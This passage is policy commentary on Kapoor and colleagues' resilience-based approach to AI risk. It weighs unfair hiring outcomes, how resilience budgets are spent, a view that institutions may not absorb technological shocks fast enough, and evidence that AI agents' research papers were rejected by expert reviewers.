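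The position's emphasis on resilience helps less with inequality than with disinformation, because resilience is suited to shocks. A society can recover well on average while every firm ranks the same applicants last. Those applicants need someone to correct the unfair decisions. Institutional reform could provide this, for example through a regulator that compares decisions across employers, but only if reformers make fairness one of their aims. Kapoor and colleagues' plan to study job disruption and measure specific harms is a start.

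A resilience budget can pay for retraining bookkeepers or for protecting power stations, and choosing between them revives the disagreement over present harms and catastrophe. Gabe and Shimi (2026), who take human extinction seriously, agree in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that institutions absorb the shocks of new technology. But they believe that society can no longer do this consistently, and that destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. If they are right, institutions may need more time than AI progress allows, which would be a reason to slow the technology as well as to strengthen society.

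Kapoor and colleagues answer partly with evidence about AI's abilities. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Better results would weaken their argument that human and organisational change will set the pace, and so weaken the case for relying so heavily on resilience. Until then, support for their plan will depend on whether people expect time to recover from AI's mistakes. Those who fear a mistake with no recovery will want more of the money spent on prevention.
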